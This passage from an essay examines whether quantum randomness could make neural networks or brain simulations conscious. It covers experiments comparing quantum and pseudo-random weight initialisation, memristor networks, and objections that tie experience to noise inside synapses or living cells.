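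Networks trained with different random numbers differ slightly even when the numbers come from the same kind of source, so comparing one network of each kind wouldn't be enough. If accuracy typically varies by 0.5 percentage points between runs, detecting an average difference of 0.1 points at three standard errors would take about 450 runs of each kind. The researchers would also have to try several pseudo-random generators, because a flaw in one of them could make the quantum networks look better, just as a flaw in R250 led to the wrong energy for a grid of magnets.

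Schilling reports no results, but others have tried simpler comparisons. In 2020 Jordan Bird and colleagues used random numbers from a quantum computer to set the starting weights of neural networks. These networks were 2.8 percentage points more accurate at classifying brain recordings than networks that started with pseudo-random numbers, but only 0.1 points more accurate at classifying accents. Decision trees did slightly worse with quantum numbers. In 2021 Raoul Heese and colleagues ran a similar test of starting weights and found no statistically significant difference, so the larger gap in the first experiment may have been due to chance. Neither team tested Schilling's full proposal, in which quantum noise would keep influencing the network after training.

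Schilling also mentions networks built from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Some of these networks have been faster or more accurate than software. But memristors also do analogue calculations inside the memory, so the advantage could come from that rather than from quantum randomness. A clear success for the quantum networks would be evidence of new physics, but it would not show that the networks felt anything.

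### Machines with physical noise

If consciousness needs only undetermined events that influence what happens next, a computer simulating a brain can have those too. It could take its random numbers from a quantum device, and its simulated thoughts would be as undetermined as the original brain's. So this version of step 3 rules out some simulations that use pseudo-random generators, but not computer simulations in general.

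A defender of step 3 could object that the random events have to happen in the right place, inside the synapses and ion channels, instead of arriving from a separate device. But engineers could build this too, by using a memristor for each synapse. Memristors vary at random from one use to the next, so each simulated synapse would have its own physical noise.

The defender could then insist that the random events have to happen in living cells. But that objection no longer depends much on randomness, because someone who thinks experience requires living cells would also deny that a computer simulating a completely deterministic brain has experience.
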